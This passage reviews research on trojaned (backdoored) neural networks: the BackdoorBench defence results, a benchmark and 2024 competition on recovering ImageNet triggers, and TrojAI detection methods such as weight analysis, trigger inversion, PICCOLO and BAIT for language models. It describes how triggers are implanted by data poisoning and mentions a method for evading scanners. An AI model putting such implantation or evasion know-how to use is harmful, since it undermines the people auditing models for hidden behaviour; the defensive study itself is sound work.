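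**Removal and clean accuracy.** Wu and colleagues write that most defences reduce the trojan's effect without much harm to clean accuracy, but the detailed figures are less encouraging. The first edition has 72 pairings of an attack with a defence on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 and a ratio of 5%. The ASR ended up below 10% in only 20 of them, and clean accuracy fell by less than five percentage points in only eight of those 20. In many of the other pairings, clean accuracy held up because the defence had done very little.

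The Blended attack, which lays a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, was especially hard to remove. These are the results for some of the defences at a ratio of 10%, with the DER calculated from the other figures:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.47% | 99.92% | 0.08% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 93.47% | 99.92% | 0.08% | 0.50 |
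| Fine-tuning | 92.78% | 96.11% | 3.57% | 0.52 |
| ANP | 86.58% | 2.19% | 61.17% | 0.95 |
| ABL | 77.30% | 0.73% | 64.52% | 0.92 |

Neural Cleanse evidently left the network unchanged. ANP and ABL removed most of the payload but lowered clean accuracy by about seven and 16 points, respectively. A defender can often choose how much clean accuracy to give up for a lower ASR. When the team varied ANP's pruning threshold against BadNets, one setting gave an ASR of 2.87% and a clean accuracy of 87.46%, and a more aggressive one gave 0.07% and 70.27%.

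Most of these figures come from a single training run. The team repeated the experiments on poisoning ratio with five random seeds and found similar trends. Neural Cleanse's results varied widely because it only sometimes detected the trojan, and ABL was unstable at low poisoning ratios.

### Looking inside the network

BackdoorBench also includes tools for studying how a trojan works, with five in the first edition, 18 in the second, and 23 in the journal version of August 2025. One of them, t-SNE, plots each image as a point in two dimensions, with images that have similar activations close together. With some attacks, the triggered images form their own cluster. Two feature attribution methods, Grad-CAM and Shapley values, can show whether the network is responding to the trigger. Another tool measures how much each neuron's average activation changes when the trigger is present.

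Wu and colleagues also devised a measure called the backdoor activation ratio. They show the network a set of images, half of them triggered, and list the images that activate each neuron most strongly. If 19 of a neuron's top 20 images contain the trigger, its ratio is 0.95. A layer's score is the highest ratio among its neurons. Across three network designs, attacks with higher scores tended to have higher ASRs. This suggests where to look for the trojan, though only ablation could show whether a neuron helps produce the payload.

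Other tools track the network during training and help explain why networks usually learn trojans quickly. The poisoned images all push the network towards the same class, so the weight changes they produce largely align, whereas clean images push it towards many classes. BadNets was an exception in the second edition, where the network sometimes learned the trojan more slowly than the ordinary classes. Wu and colleagues think the random changes made to images during training disrupted the small square too easily. A defence such as ABL, which relies on trojans being learned quickly, could miss a trojan like this.

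The experiments also showed that a network often responds to triggers that were not in its training data. A network that learned the Blended trojan from a very faint picture also responded to a stronger version of the same picture, but a network trained on the stronger version responded much less reliably to the faint one. In another attack, the trigger is a string of text hidden in the image, and many other strings of the same length also worked. The trigger a tester records as the correct answer may therefore be only one of many that work.

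Most of these tools need triggered images, so they are much less useful to an auditor who has only the network and some clean photographs.

### Language models and other successors

BackdoorBench is still mainly a benchmark for image classifiers. The first edition had a small module for text classifiers, with two attacks and one defence, which deletes words that look out of place. Neither attack relied on such words, and the defence mostly failed. On film reviews, for example, it lowered one attack's ASR only from 94.08% to 90.42%. In 2024 the team planned to extend the benchmark to large language models and other generative models, but the 2025 journal version still reports 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 evaluations.

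Other groups have built benchmarks with similar names. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers language models that write open-ended text, with eight attack strategies, seven scenarios, six model architectures and seven defences. The attacks include poisoning the training data, altering weights directly, manipulating activations, and hijacking the model's written reasoning. In a 2026 review of the benchmark, Reese and colleagues write that it showed such attacks to be generally feasible and gave some indication that larger models are more vulnerable to certain trojans. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which generate images, and *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) covers several types of data.

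Robust accuracy is hard to apply to open-ended text because a request for advice has many acceptable answers, whereas a triggered photograph of a dog has one correct label. To check whether a repaired language model has recovered, a tester must judge the quality of its answers or compare them with those of a clean control.

### What BackdoorBench does not test

None of these scores measures whether a person understands the trojan. Even Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger, is scored on the repaired network, and nobody has to identify what the reconstruction shows. The ASR is also measured with the trigger that the attacker chose, so a low score doesn't rule out a surviving trojan that this trigger doesn't activate.

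Adding a human test would be hard because people can't see many of the triggers. The second edition classes 12 of its 20 attacks as having invisible triggers, including faint waves across the image and slight warping. If a volunteer can't describe a trigger that people can't see, that tells us little about the interpretability tool, so tests of human understanding, like the one Casper and colleagues built, need visible triggers.

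## Finding the trigger in image classifiers

Casper and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark on ResNet50, a widely used classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the public dataset ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on poisoned data to implant 12 trojans in the same model. They then tested whether feature attribution methods could mark the trigger in images that contained it, and whether feature synthesis methods could construct the trigger without access to it.

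### Twelve trojans in one network

Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face. The team pasted 64-by-64-pixel pictures into one in every 3,000 training images, which were 224 by 224 pixels. They varied the position and colours and blurred the edges so that the network could not simply associate a sharp-edged square with the label "bullfrog". Style trojans respond to the look of the whole image. The team made these by applying style transfer, which repaints one image in the colours and textures of another, to one in every 3,000 images. Natural feature trojans respond to an object already in the photograph, so the team changed only the labels, for about one in every 1,500 images.

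| Trigger | Type | Works on | Payload | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
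| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin monkey | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Mobile phone | 37.2% |
| Doughnut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The team drew the target classes at random, so the trigger can't be guessed from the payload. Four of the trojans each work on only one class of image. For example, the green star should make the network label a wallet as an orangutan but have no effect on how it labels a dog. Like the TrojAI researchers, the team taught the network this limit by also adding the trigger to other objects without changing their labels.

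Implanting the trojans lowered the network's clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The natural feature trojans may be the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet learns by itself to associate forks with food. They are also by far the weakest. The network classifies a photograph containing a fork as "cicada" less than a third of the time, so someone who correctly guessed the fork and tried it on two or three photographs might well conclude that the guess was wrong.

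### Marking a trigger that is in the image

In the first test, the team gave 16 attribution methods an easy task. The images contained a patch trigger, and each method only had to mark where it was. The team used 100 images with a trojaned ResNet50, then repeated the test with VGG-19, an older design.

An attribution method assigns every pixel a number between −1 and 1 for its influence on the answer. The correct map is known, because the team pasted the patch in. It has a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The score is the correlation between the two maps,

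$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the method's number for pixel *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>* is the correct value, and the bars denote averages over the image. A perfect map scores 1, and a map unrelated to the patch scores about 0.

For comparison, the team also scored an edge detector, which marks places where an image's brightness changes abruptly. It doesn't use the network at all, so its score depends only on the image. Most of the 16 methods scored little or no better. Five did modestly better on average, and only one, occlusion, beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the network's output changes. On the project's website, Casper and colleagues add that a poor score doesn't make a method useless, but that an edge detector is not a hard baseline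 to beat.

The correlation penalises a method that locates the patch correctly but marks only part of it. If a method marks just the patch's outline, two pixels wide, and nothing else in the image, *r* is only about 0.34, because most of the pixels inside the patch are unmarked. This favours occlusion, which covers whole blocks of pixels. It doesn't explain why some methods did worse than the edge detector, though, since an edge detector also mostly marks outlines.

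In an earlier experiment, *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used a second measure that doesn't depend on shape in this way. They implanted trojans in 36 networks, with triggers of various sizes, shapes, colours and textures, and tested seven attribution methods. They drew a rectangle around the area each method marked and measured how much it overlapped with the trigger. Then they replaced the pixels inside the rectangle with the original ones and checked whether the network returned to the correct label. If it did, the method had found enough of the trigger to disable it.

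No method was best on every network. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an image, restored the correct label most often in 14 of the 18 networks that had eight target classes, but in only eight of the 18 that had one. Its average overlap with the trigger ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, marked only the edges of large triggers in one network design. Restoring those edges left enough of the trigger in place that the network still misclassified the image.

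Occlusion did much worse here than in the 2023 benchmark. With 60-pixel triggers on ResNet50, its average overlap was 0.54 when the trigger was always in the same corner but 0.11 when the position varied. Lin and colleagues blame the fixed steps in which the covering square moves across the image. They used each method's default settings, so occlusion's success in 2023 may have depended on settings that an auditor would have to choose without knowing the trigger's size.

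Other researchers had reached similar conclusions with different kinds of faults. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions help people identify simple bugs in a network. In 2022, Denain and Steinhardt compared visualisations from normal and anomalous networks and found that the methods did poorly at detecting the anomalies. Reviewing this work, Casper and colleagues write that attribution methods have often failed to beat trivial baselines. They think testing with trojans takes less work, because it needs only one network and a program can score the results.

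### Constructing a trigger from nothing

In the second test, the tools had no triggered images. The team gave each tool the target class, and the source class if there was one, and the tool had to produce pictures of whatever makes the network output the target class. They tested seven existing methods and two of their own.

The adversarial patch is the simplest to describe. It begins with a square of random pixels, *δ*, and adjusts them step by step to minimise

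$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau,\,\ell}\Big[L\big(f(x\oplus_{\ell}\tau(\delta)),\,t\big)\Big]+\lambda R(\delta)$$

Here *x* is an ordinary photograph, *τ* is a random transformation of the patch, and *x* ⊕<sub>ℓ</sub> *τ(δ)* is the photograph with the transformed patch pasted in at a random position *ℓ*. The loss *L* is small when the network *f* confidently gives the target answer *t*. *R* penalises patches whose neighbouring pixels differ a lot, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. Averaging over photographs, transformations and positions forces the patch to work in general, not just in one image.

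Unfortunately, many patches satisfy this condition, and most of them don't look like anything recognizable. The other methods differ mainly in which pictures they allow.

TABOR is a trigger reconstruction method that extends Neural Cleanse, one of the defences in BackdoorBench, with penalties meant to keep the reconstructed trigger compact. In its original tests, TABOR recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger ones.

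Feature visualisation constructs a whole image that strongly activates one neuron, rather than pasting something into a photograph. The team tried it on the output neuron for the target class and on the ten neurons in the previous layer that raised the target output the most when their activations were doubled. They tried two ways of representing the image. The Fourier method builds it from waves, and the CPPN method uses a small network that turns each pixel's coordinates into a colour, which tends to give smoother shapes.

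Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. The method adjusts the numbers inside the generator rather than the pixels, so the patch is more likely to resemble an object. Casper and colleagues' first new method fine-tunes the generator itself, which can then produce any number of patches for the same target.

Their second method, SNAFUE, returns real photographs. It first makes ten synthetic patches with a generator and records the activations they cause in the network's second-to-last layer. It then searches 265,457 small natural images for the 300 that cause the most similar activations, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class. Finally, it pastes those 300 into test photographs and keeps the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target. A natural image is easier to describe than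 a synthetic one. But when the team added the four true patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE returned the right one among its top ten in only two cases.

### What a thousand people recognised

To judge the pictures, the team hired 1,000 contractors and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, a contractor looked at ten pictures from the tool and chose which of eight features they most resembled. The team chose wrong options similar to the trigger in colour or meaning to make the questions moderately difficult. Nobody took part in more than one group, and the team excluded people who failed a simple attention check.

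Averaging the published results over the four trojans of each type gives these shares of correct answers:

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Visualisation, target neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
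| Visualisation, target neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Someone who guesses at random gets 12.5%, so three of the tools did little or no better than guessing. Part of the 49% must also come from guesses. If a share *k* of people recognise the trigger and the rest pick one of the eight options at random, the share of correct answers is *k* + (1 − *k*)/8, and solving for *k* gives

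$$k=\frac{0.49-0.125}{1-0.125}\approx 0.42$$

On this estimate, even all nine tools together let people recognise the trigger about 42% of the time.

The estimate is rough because people who don't recognise anything don't choose at random. TABOR's pictures look like noise, but 45% of viewers chose the right answer for the jellybeans and only 1% for the fork. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the jellybeans than like the other options. With all nine tools, the average for style trojans was 7.5%, which would make *k* negative.

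How well the network had learned a trojan didn't predict whether people could identify it. The style trojans worked at least 82% of the time, yet no tool revealed them. The natural feature trojans worked less than half the time, and the best tools made them obvious. Much of this is probably because most of the tools look for something to paste into a photograph, and jaguar fur spread across the whole image can't be pasted in. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because people chose among words for natural features but among pictures for patches and styles.

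Visualising inner neurons worked less well than visualising the target neuron, at least with the CPPN method. Casper and colleagues think a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so pictures of single neurons mostly add distractions.

For each of the eight patch and natural feature trojans, at least one tool led 69% or more of its viewers to the right answer, and the success rate of the best tool for each trojan averaged 89%. People who saw the output of every tool averaged only 70% on the same eight. They saw the helpful pictures mixed with many misleading ones and, as an auditor would, had to judge them without knowing which to trust.

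The ranking of the best tools is not well established. Each result has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and the combined tools' lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant. More importantly, there are only 12 trojans. The fine-tuned generator scored 100% on the sandwich and 1% on the fork, so different objects could have changed its average a lot.

Hiring 1,000 people for every comparison is expensive, so the team also tried to automate the survey with CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that measures how well images match one another or text. CLIP compared each picture with the eight options. Its average confidence in the correct option over the 12 trojans ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine tools. CLIP often recognised the sandwich, but its confidence in the smiley face never exceeded 15%, although 97% of people recognised it with the best tool. A researcher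 who relied on CLIP would have concluded that every tool was close to useless. The team also had one model caption SNAFUE's images and ChatGPT summarise the captions. The summaries mentioned cats and children but missed subtler features the images shared. Newer models might do much better.

### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, then used the same 12 trojans. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's web page, lists a $4,000 prize for the new method that beat the 49% record by the most. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each trojan, and the organisers showed them to 100 contractors as before. The page lists another $4,000 for identifying four natural feature trojans that the team had implanted in the same network and kept secret.

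A team led by Jieun Yun at the South Korean university UNIST won the competition and set a new record. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the winning method as a modified version of the fine-tuned generator. It penalises patches that look like the target class and compares the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's. For example, if the trojaned network confuses a bucket with things that resemble an apple and the clean network doesn't, the trigger may be an apple.

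Second place went to FEUD, by Hayden Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. FEUD optimises a patch, uses CLIP-based software to describe it, and then gives the patch and the description to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch as a realistic picture. The results that Reese and colleagues report for each trojan average about 45%. The two entries ranked below FEUD can't have scored higher, so only the winner beat the old record.

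FEUD's descriptions show how these methods succeed and fail. It described the fork as "a fork that is sitting on a plate", and 85% of people chose correctly. It described the apple as "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", and 3% chose correctly. The jaguar trojan makes the network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD described a dog standing in the grass. It had evidently found features of the target class instead of the trigger, even though its designers had added a penalty to prevent this. On the four style trojans, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time on average, the same as guessing.

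In third place, Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs doesn't produce pictures at all. It starts from a list of words that a language model associates with ImageNet's classes. For each word *c*, it uses CLIP to calculate a vector *v<sub>c</sub>* that represents the concept in the classifier's own activations. It then measures how much the output for the target class, *f<sub>t</sub>*, would rise if the activations *h* moved slightly in that direction:

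$$S(c)=\nabla_h f_t(h)\cdot v_c$$

Ranking words by *S* alone would mostly return ordinary features of the target class. Nicolson therefore also calculated *S* for the original ResNet50 and ranked the words by the difference. "Feathers" should influence whether an image is classified as a spoonbill about equally in both networks, while "doughnut" should influence it only in the trojaned one.

In the fourth entry, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow optimised pixels directly with very few restrictions. They encouraged variety so that the trojan would appear alongside the class's natural features, but those features still tended to dominate.

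For the secret trojans, entrants knew the four target classes and could submit one guess for each trigger, with no list of options to choose from:

| Method | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Potted plant* |
| Winning generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
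| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE (entered by Hieu Minh Nguyen) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so two entries found all four secret triggers, even though the trojans worked on only 17.6% to 40% of images. This suggests that the survey understates what a tool can do for an expert, since TextCAVs came third with the contractors but Nicolson found every secret trigger with it. However, all four secrets were natural feature trojans, the type that the 2023 tools had handled best. The four published natural feature triggers had also all been food or cutlery, which may have made a spoon and a carrot easier to guess.

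The two successful entries were also the only ones that compared the trojaned network with a clean one. With five entries this could be chance, but there is good reason to expect the comparison to help. Some of the wrong guesses seem to reflect real associations the network learned. A classifier probably does associate boxing gloves with punching bags, and a barrel looks rather like a drum. A clean copy would have the same associations, so the comparison rules them out, though many auditors won't have a clean copy.

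Casper and colleagues conclude from the two rounds that people can use current tools to find patch and natural feature trojans, but that style trojans are still hard to find. They can't tell whether the tools fail to reconstruct the styles or the contractors fail to recognise them.

### Knowing the target class in advance

All these results depend on the user specifying which wrong answer to investigate. Moore and Shriver, who published FEUD's code, even ask the user to supply five typical images of the target class. A real auditor who suspects a trojan would rarely know that it makes the classifier label images as cicadas.

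An auditor could run the tool on every class. With ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the auditor would have to look through 10,000 pictures, which would be tedious but possible. A trojan like the green star works on only one source class, so the auditor would have to try 999,000 pairs of source and target classes and look through nearly ten million pictures.

Most of the pictures would show something that does fool the network, which is a bigger problem than their number. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18, for 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses. For all but one pair, it found a natural image that produced the wrong answer when pasted into at least one photograph. Some of these weaknesses were as odd as a trojan. For example, pictures of cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons. Among the best natural images for each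 pair, 19% worked on at least half of the photographs tested, so a planted trigger that worked 31% of the time wouldn't stand out.

Unrelated classes are less of a problem, at least for natural images. When the team tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic-related objects such as fire engines, only one natural image in 1,000 worked at least half the time. A natural image that reliably made the classifier label everything a cicada would therefore be suspicious. But synthetic patches usually worked more than half the time, even between clothing and traffic, so a successful synthetic patch is poor evidence that anyone planted a trojan.

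However, knowing the payload doesn't reveal the trigger. Three of the nine tools had the target class and still scored about the same as guessing. A starker example is a 2023 competition on language models, described in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). Entrants received the exact text that each trojan produces and had to find the phrases that trigger it. The best run found inputs that produced the text 98.7% of the time, but these inputs differed from the true triggers. Their similarity score was 0.167, barely above the 0.14 that randomly chosen sentences achieved.

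The objection limits what the 49% means, but the comparison between the nine tools is still fair because they all had the same information. The benchmark measures how well a tool helps someone explain a wrong answer that is already under suspicion, so an auditor who has to find the suspicious class first should expect to do worse. Some work on reconstruction concentrates on that earlier step. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model guided by the classifier and measures how well the method separates trojaned networks from clean ones, which does not require anyone to recognise the trigger.

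## Telling trojaned models from clean ones

The people who looked for a fork or a smiley face in an ImageNet classifier knew from the start that the network was trojaned, but a company that buys a network doesn't know whether it is. In a detection test, the tester therefore gives a program many networks, some trojaned and some clean, and the program returns the probability that each one contains a trojan. The TrojAI programme began running such tests in 2020, and the final report by Reese and colleagues describes the results.

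### Hidden networks and a public leaderboard

For each round, the TrojAI test team trained a new collection of networks and usually divided it into three sets. It published the training set with labels, so that research teams could build detectors, and kept the test and holdout sets on its own machines. Keeping the test networks private prevented researchers from examining suspicious ones by hand, because the programme wanted detectors that work automatically. Teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained software, at most about twice a day, and the server ran them without an internet connection. NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a public leaderboard of the results, and teams from outside the programme could also enter.

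The 19,264 networks covered many kinds of task. These counts include the networks for later rounds on removing trojans:

| Kind of network | Example of a trojan | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | A coloured polygon turns one traffic sign into another | 6,790 |
| Object detectors | A patch on a zebra makes the network miss it | 918 |
| Smaller text models | A phrase changes the answer to a question | 6,882 |
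| Large language models | A phrase makes the model produce a fixed sentence | 194 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | A cross-shaped pattern makes the agent walk into lava | 1,912 |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | Extra bytes make the network misidentify a file | 2,568 |

The first round provided 1,000 labelled networks for training, but some later rounds provided only one clean network and one trojaned one, to encourage detectors that didn't need many examples.

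### Scoring a list of probabilities

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises a probability for being far from the truth:

$$\text{cross-entropy}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

*N* is the number of networks, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the detector's probability that network *i* is trojaned, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that network is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. Lower scores are better. A detector that outputs 50% for every network scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that.

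Suppose a detector gives three trojaned networks probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, for a cross-entropy of 0.44. Another detector ranks the six networks in the same order but gives more extreme probabilities: 0.999, 0.99 and 0.01 for the trojaned networks, and 0.98, 0.002 and 0.001 for the clean ones. Its cross-entropy is 1.42, much worse than giving every network 0.5, because two of those extreme probabilities are badly wrong. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent a lot of time adjusting their numbers instead of improving their detectors.

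The programme therefore switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends only on how a detector ranks the networks. AUC is the share of pairs of one trojaned and one clean network in which the detector gives the trojaned one the higher probability. Both invented detectors rank eight of the nine pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.89. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

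A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms in practice, because about half of TrojAI's networks were trojaned and most networks that people download presumably are not. If 500 of 1,000 networks are trojaned, a detector that flags 90% of trojaned networks and 10% of clean ones would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only ten are trojaned, it would raise nine correct alarms and 99 false ones.

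### Looking for traces in the weights

Implanting a trojan changes a network's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of the change without running the network. In one version, researchers take a set of networks labelled as trojaned or clean and calculate summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread. They then train an ordinary classifier to tell trojaned networks from clean ones using these statistics. This method achieved an AUC of 0.99 in a round with small PDF malware detectors of two to seven layers.

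Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found a trace that is easier to explain. A trigger that works on every image has to make the network choose the target class whatever else the image shows. Each class has its own row of weights in the final layer, and the target's row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The researchers add up each row and apply a standard statistical test for outliers, which can also indicate which class is the target. This reasoning applies only to triggers that work on every class of image.

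*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) detects trojans from a network's individual weights. The method usually begins by subtracting the weights of a reference model. It then selects the 1,000 weights that best separate trojaned from clean networks in the training set and fits a logistic regression to them. The regression computes a weighted sum of these values and converts it to a probability that the network is trojaned.

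This makes sense if the tester fine-tuned all the networks from the same public model, because a weight in a given position then has a similar role in each. In networks that start from different random weights, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so weights in the same position can have different roles. Sorting the weights within each layer by size makes such networks comparable, but discards each weight's original position.

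The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge was a good test of sorting the weights, because its networks started from random weights. The organisers had also designed the trojans to evade detection. According to Reese and colleagues, sorting raised the AUC on the challenge's handwritten-digit classifiers from 0.54 to 0.87. In TrojAI's 2023 question-answering round, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

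Weight analysis also became less accurate as networks grew, with the same dataset and type of trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can carry a trojan through many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger changes to fewer weights. A large network trained on a simple task has even more spare capacity. They caution that larger networks also give the detector more numbers to sort through, so it needs more training examples to avoid being misled by coincidences.

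### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion runs the network repeatedly to try to reconstruct an input that would activate a trojan. For an image classifier, it optimises a patch for each possible target class, much as the tools in the ImageNet benchmark did, and tries to make each patch as small as possible. It then checks whether any patch is small and effective enough to be suspicious. An attacker who implanted a trojan has already built a shortcut to the target class, so the search should find a small, effective patch more easily for that class than for others. Unlike the ImageNet benchmark, trigger inversion doesn't require anyone to supply the target class or recognise what the patch shows.

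Running the full optimisation for every class takes a long time. K-Arm, a method from a team led by Purdue University, optimises one class at a time, prioritising those whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors are even harder to scan because they label many regions of each image. In the August 2022 round, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per network, while the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN drops unpromising regions as it runs, and finished in a few hundred seconds.

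These are the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for the two approaches in four of the rounds:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. The results in the table are less clear, and the two object-detection rounds suggest that the comparison depends on how closely the labelled examples resemble the test networks. The resemblance was close in the first round, which used one dataset and two network designs. The second round used several datasets and more designs. The linear method fell from 0.96 to 0.52, which is almost the same as guessing,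 while trigger inversion lost very little.

The Purdue team found that patches could also fool clean object detectors more than half the time, while its reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate alone can't separate trojaned detectors from clean ones, so ODSCAN also uses the network's confidence about individual objects. Attackers can train trojans to evade this kind of search with GRASP, a method that one of TrojAI's teams developed.

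### Why methods for images rarely worked on text

Trigger inversion relies on gradients, which makes it harder to apply to text than to images. A search can make a pixel slightly redder and measure whether that helps, but it can't change a word slightly. Penalties that keep an image patch small and compact also don't transfer directly to a phrase. Reese and colleagues found that the general idea usually carried over from one kind of model to another, but only after the teams had done a lot of new work.

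PICCOLO, another Purdue method, replaces the unknown trigger word with a mixture of every word in the vocabulary. The proportions can change gradually, so PICCOLO can use gradients to adjust them, and the words with the largest proportions become suspects. PICCOLO doesn't try to reconstruct the whole trigger phrase, since its length is unknown. Instead, it reports a trojan if the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the suspects. On 3,839 text models, it detected trojans with an AUC of around 0.9.

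For large language models, the same group searched for the payload instead. Its method, BAIT, applies to models that have learned to produce a fixed sentence. Given the first word of that sentence, such a model should produce the rest with high probability, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each possible first word to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way after every prompt. For example, if the payload were "Michael! He is the best!", a model asked about gardening and then given "Michael" might still complete the sentence.

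BAIT had an AUC of 1.00 in the 2024 language-model round and averaged 0.98 in a larger evaluation of 125 models, compared with 0.61 for the methods it replaced. But the 2024 test set had only 12 models, and all the trojans used fixed phrases, which the test team thought made them easier to detect. A payload that the model words differently each time, such as the advertisements in later TrojAI models, would leave no single sentence for BAIT to find.

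The models in that round had also learned their trojans very well, since the rules required an attack success rate above 95%. The test team later tried the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on models that had missed this requirement. Their results varied a lot, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Weak trojans were much less of a problem in the 2023 question-answering round, where the median fall in AUC was below 0.05.

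### Detectors that fit one set of networks

A detector trained on labelled networks can overfit to them instead of learning what trojans have in common. To measure this, the test team ran each detector from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the networks from all three. The task hardly changed between rounds, so a general detector should have done well on all of them.

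Most detectors did not carry over well from one round of networks to another. The detectors that the Purdue team and its partners submitted in August did well on the August networks, somewhat worse on the December ones and poorly on the February ones. By February 2021, the team had detectors that also worked on the August networks and did reasonably well on the December ones. A rival team led by SRI International did well on the February networks, but its detectors failed to carry over to either earlier round, so success in the latest round didn't guarantee that a detector was more general.

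The test team also compared scores on the public training set with scores on the hidden sets. Three of the Purdue team's early submissions in February 2021 did very well on the training networks and poorly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones, and reached the target for the round. With only the training scores, the Purdue team would have chosen the wrong detector.

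Repeated submissions create another risk, because a team can tune its detector to score better on the test set without improving the detector in general. The holdout set was meant to catch this. In the examples Reese and colleagues examined, test scores were not noticeably better than holdout scores, so such tuning doesn't seem to have distorted the leaderboard.

Accuracy also varied with details of training that had no obvious connection to the trigger. In the August 2022 object-detection round, the better detectors correctly classified 94% of networks trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but only 75% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so training length may not have caused the gap. Still, a single AUC can hide large differences in accuracy between groups of networks, and a buyer may not know which group a purchased network belongs to.

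### Being right without finding the trojan

Weight analysis can correctly classify every network in a test and still reveal almost nothing about the trojans. Most versions output only a probability that a network is trojaned. Someone with 108 flagged networks, nine of them trojaned, can't use that probability to show that a particular network is dangerous or to find out what would trigger its trojan.

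A user can at least test a reconstructed trigger by pasting it into new photographs and seeing whether the network makes the predicted mistake. Among other inversion methods, PICCOLO may identify only a few likely words, and BAIT finds the payload but not the phrase that triggers it. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen large numbers of networks quickly and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones.

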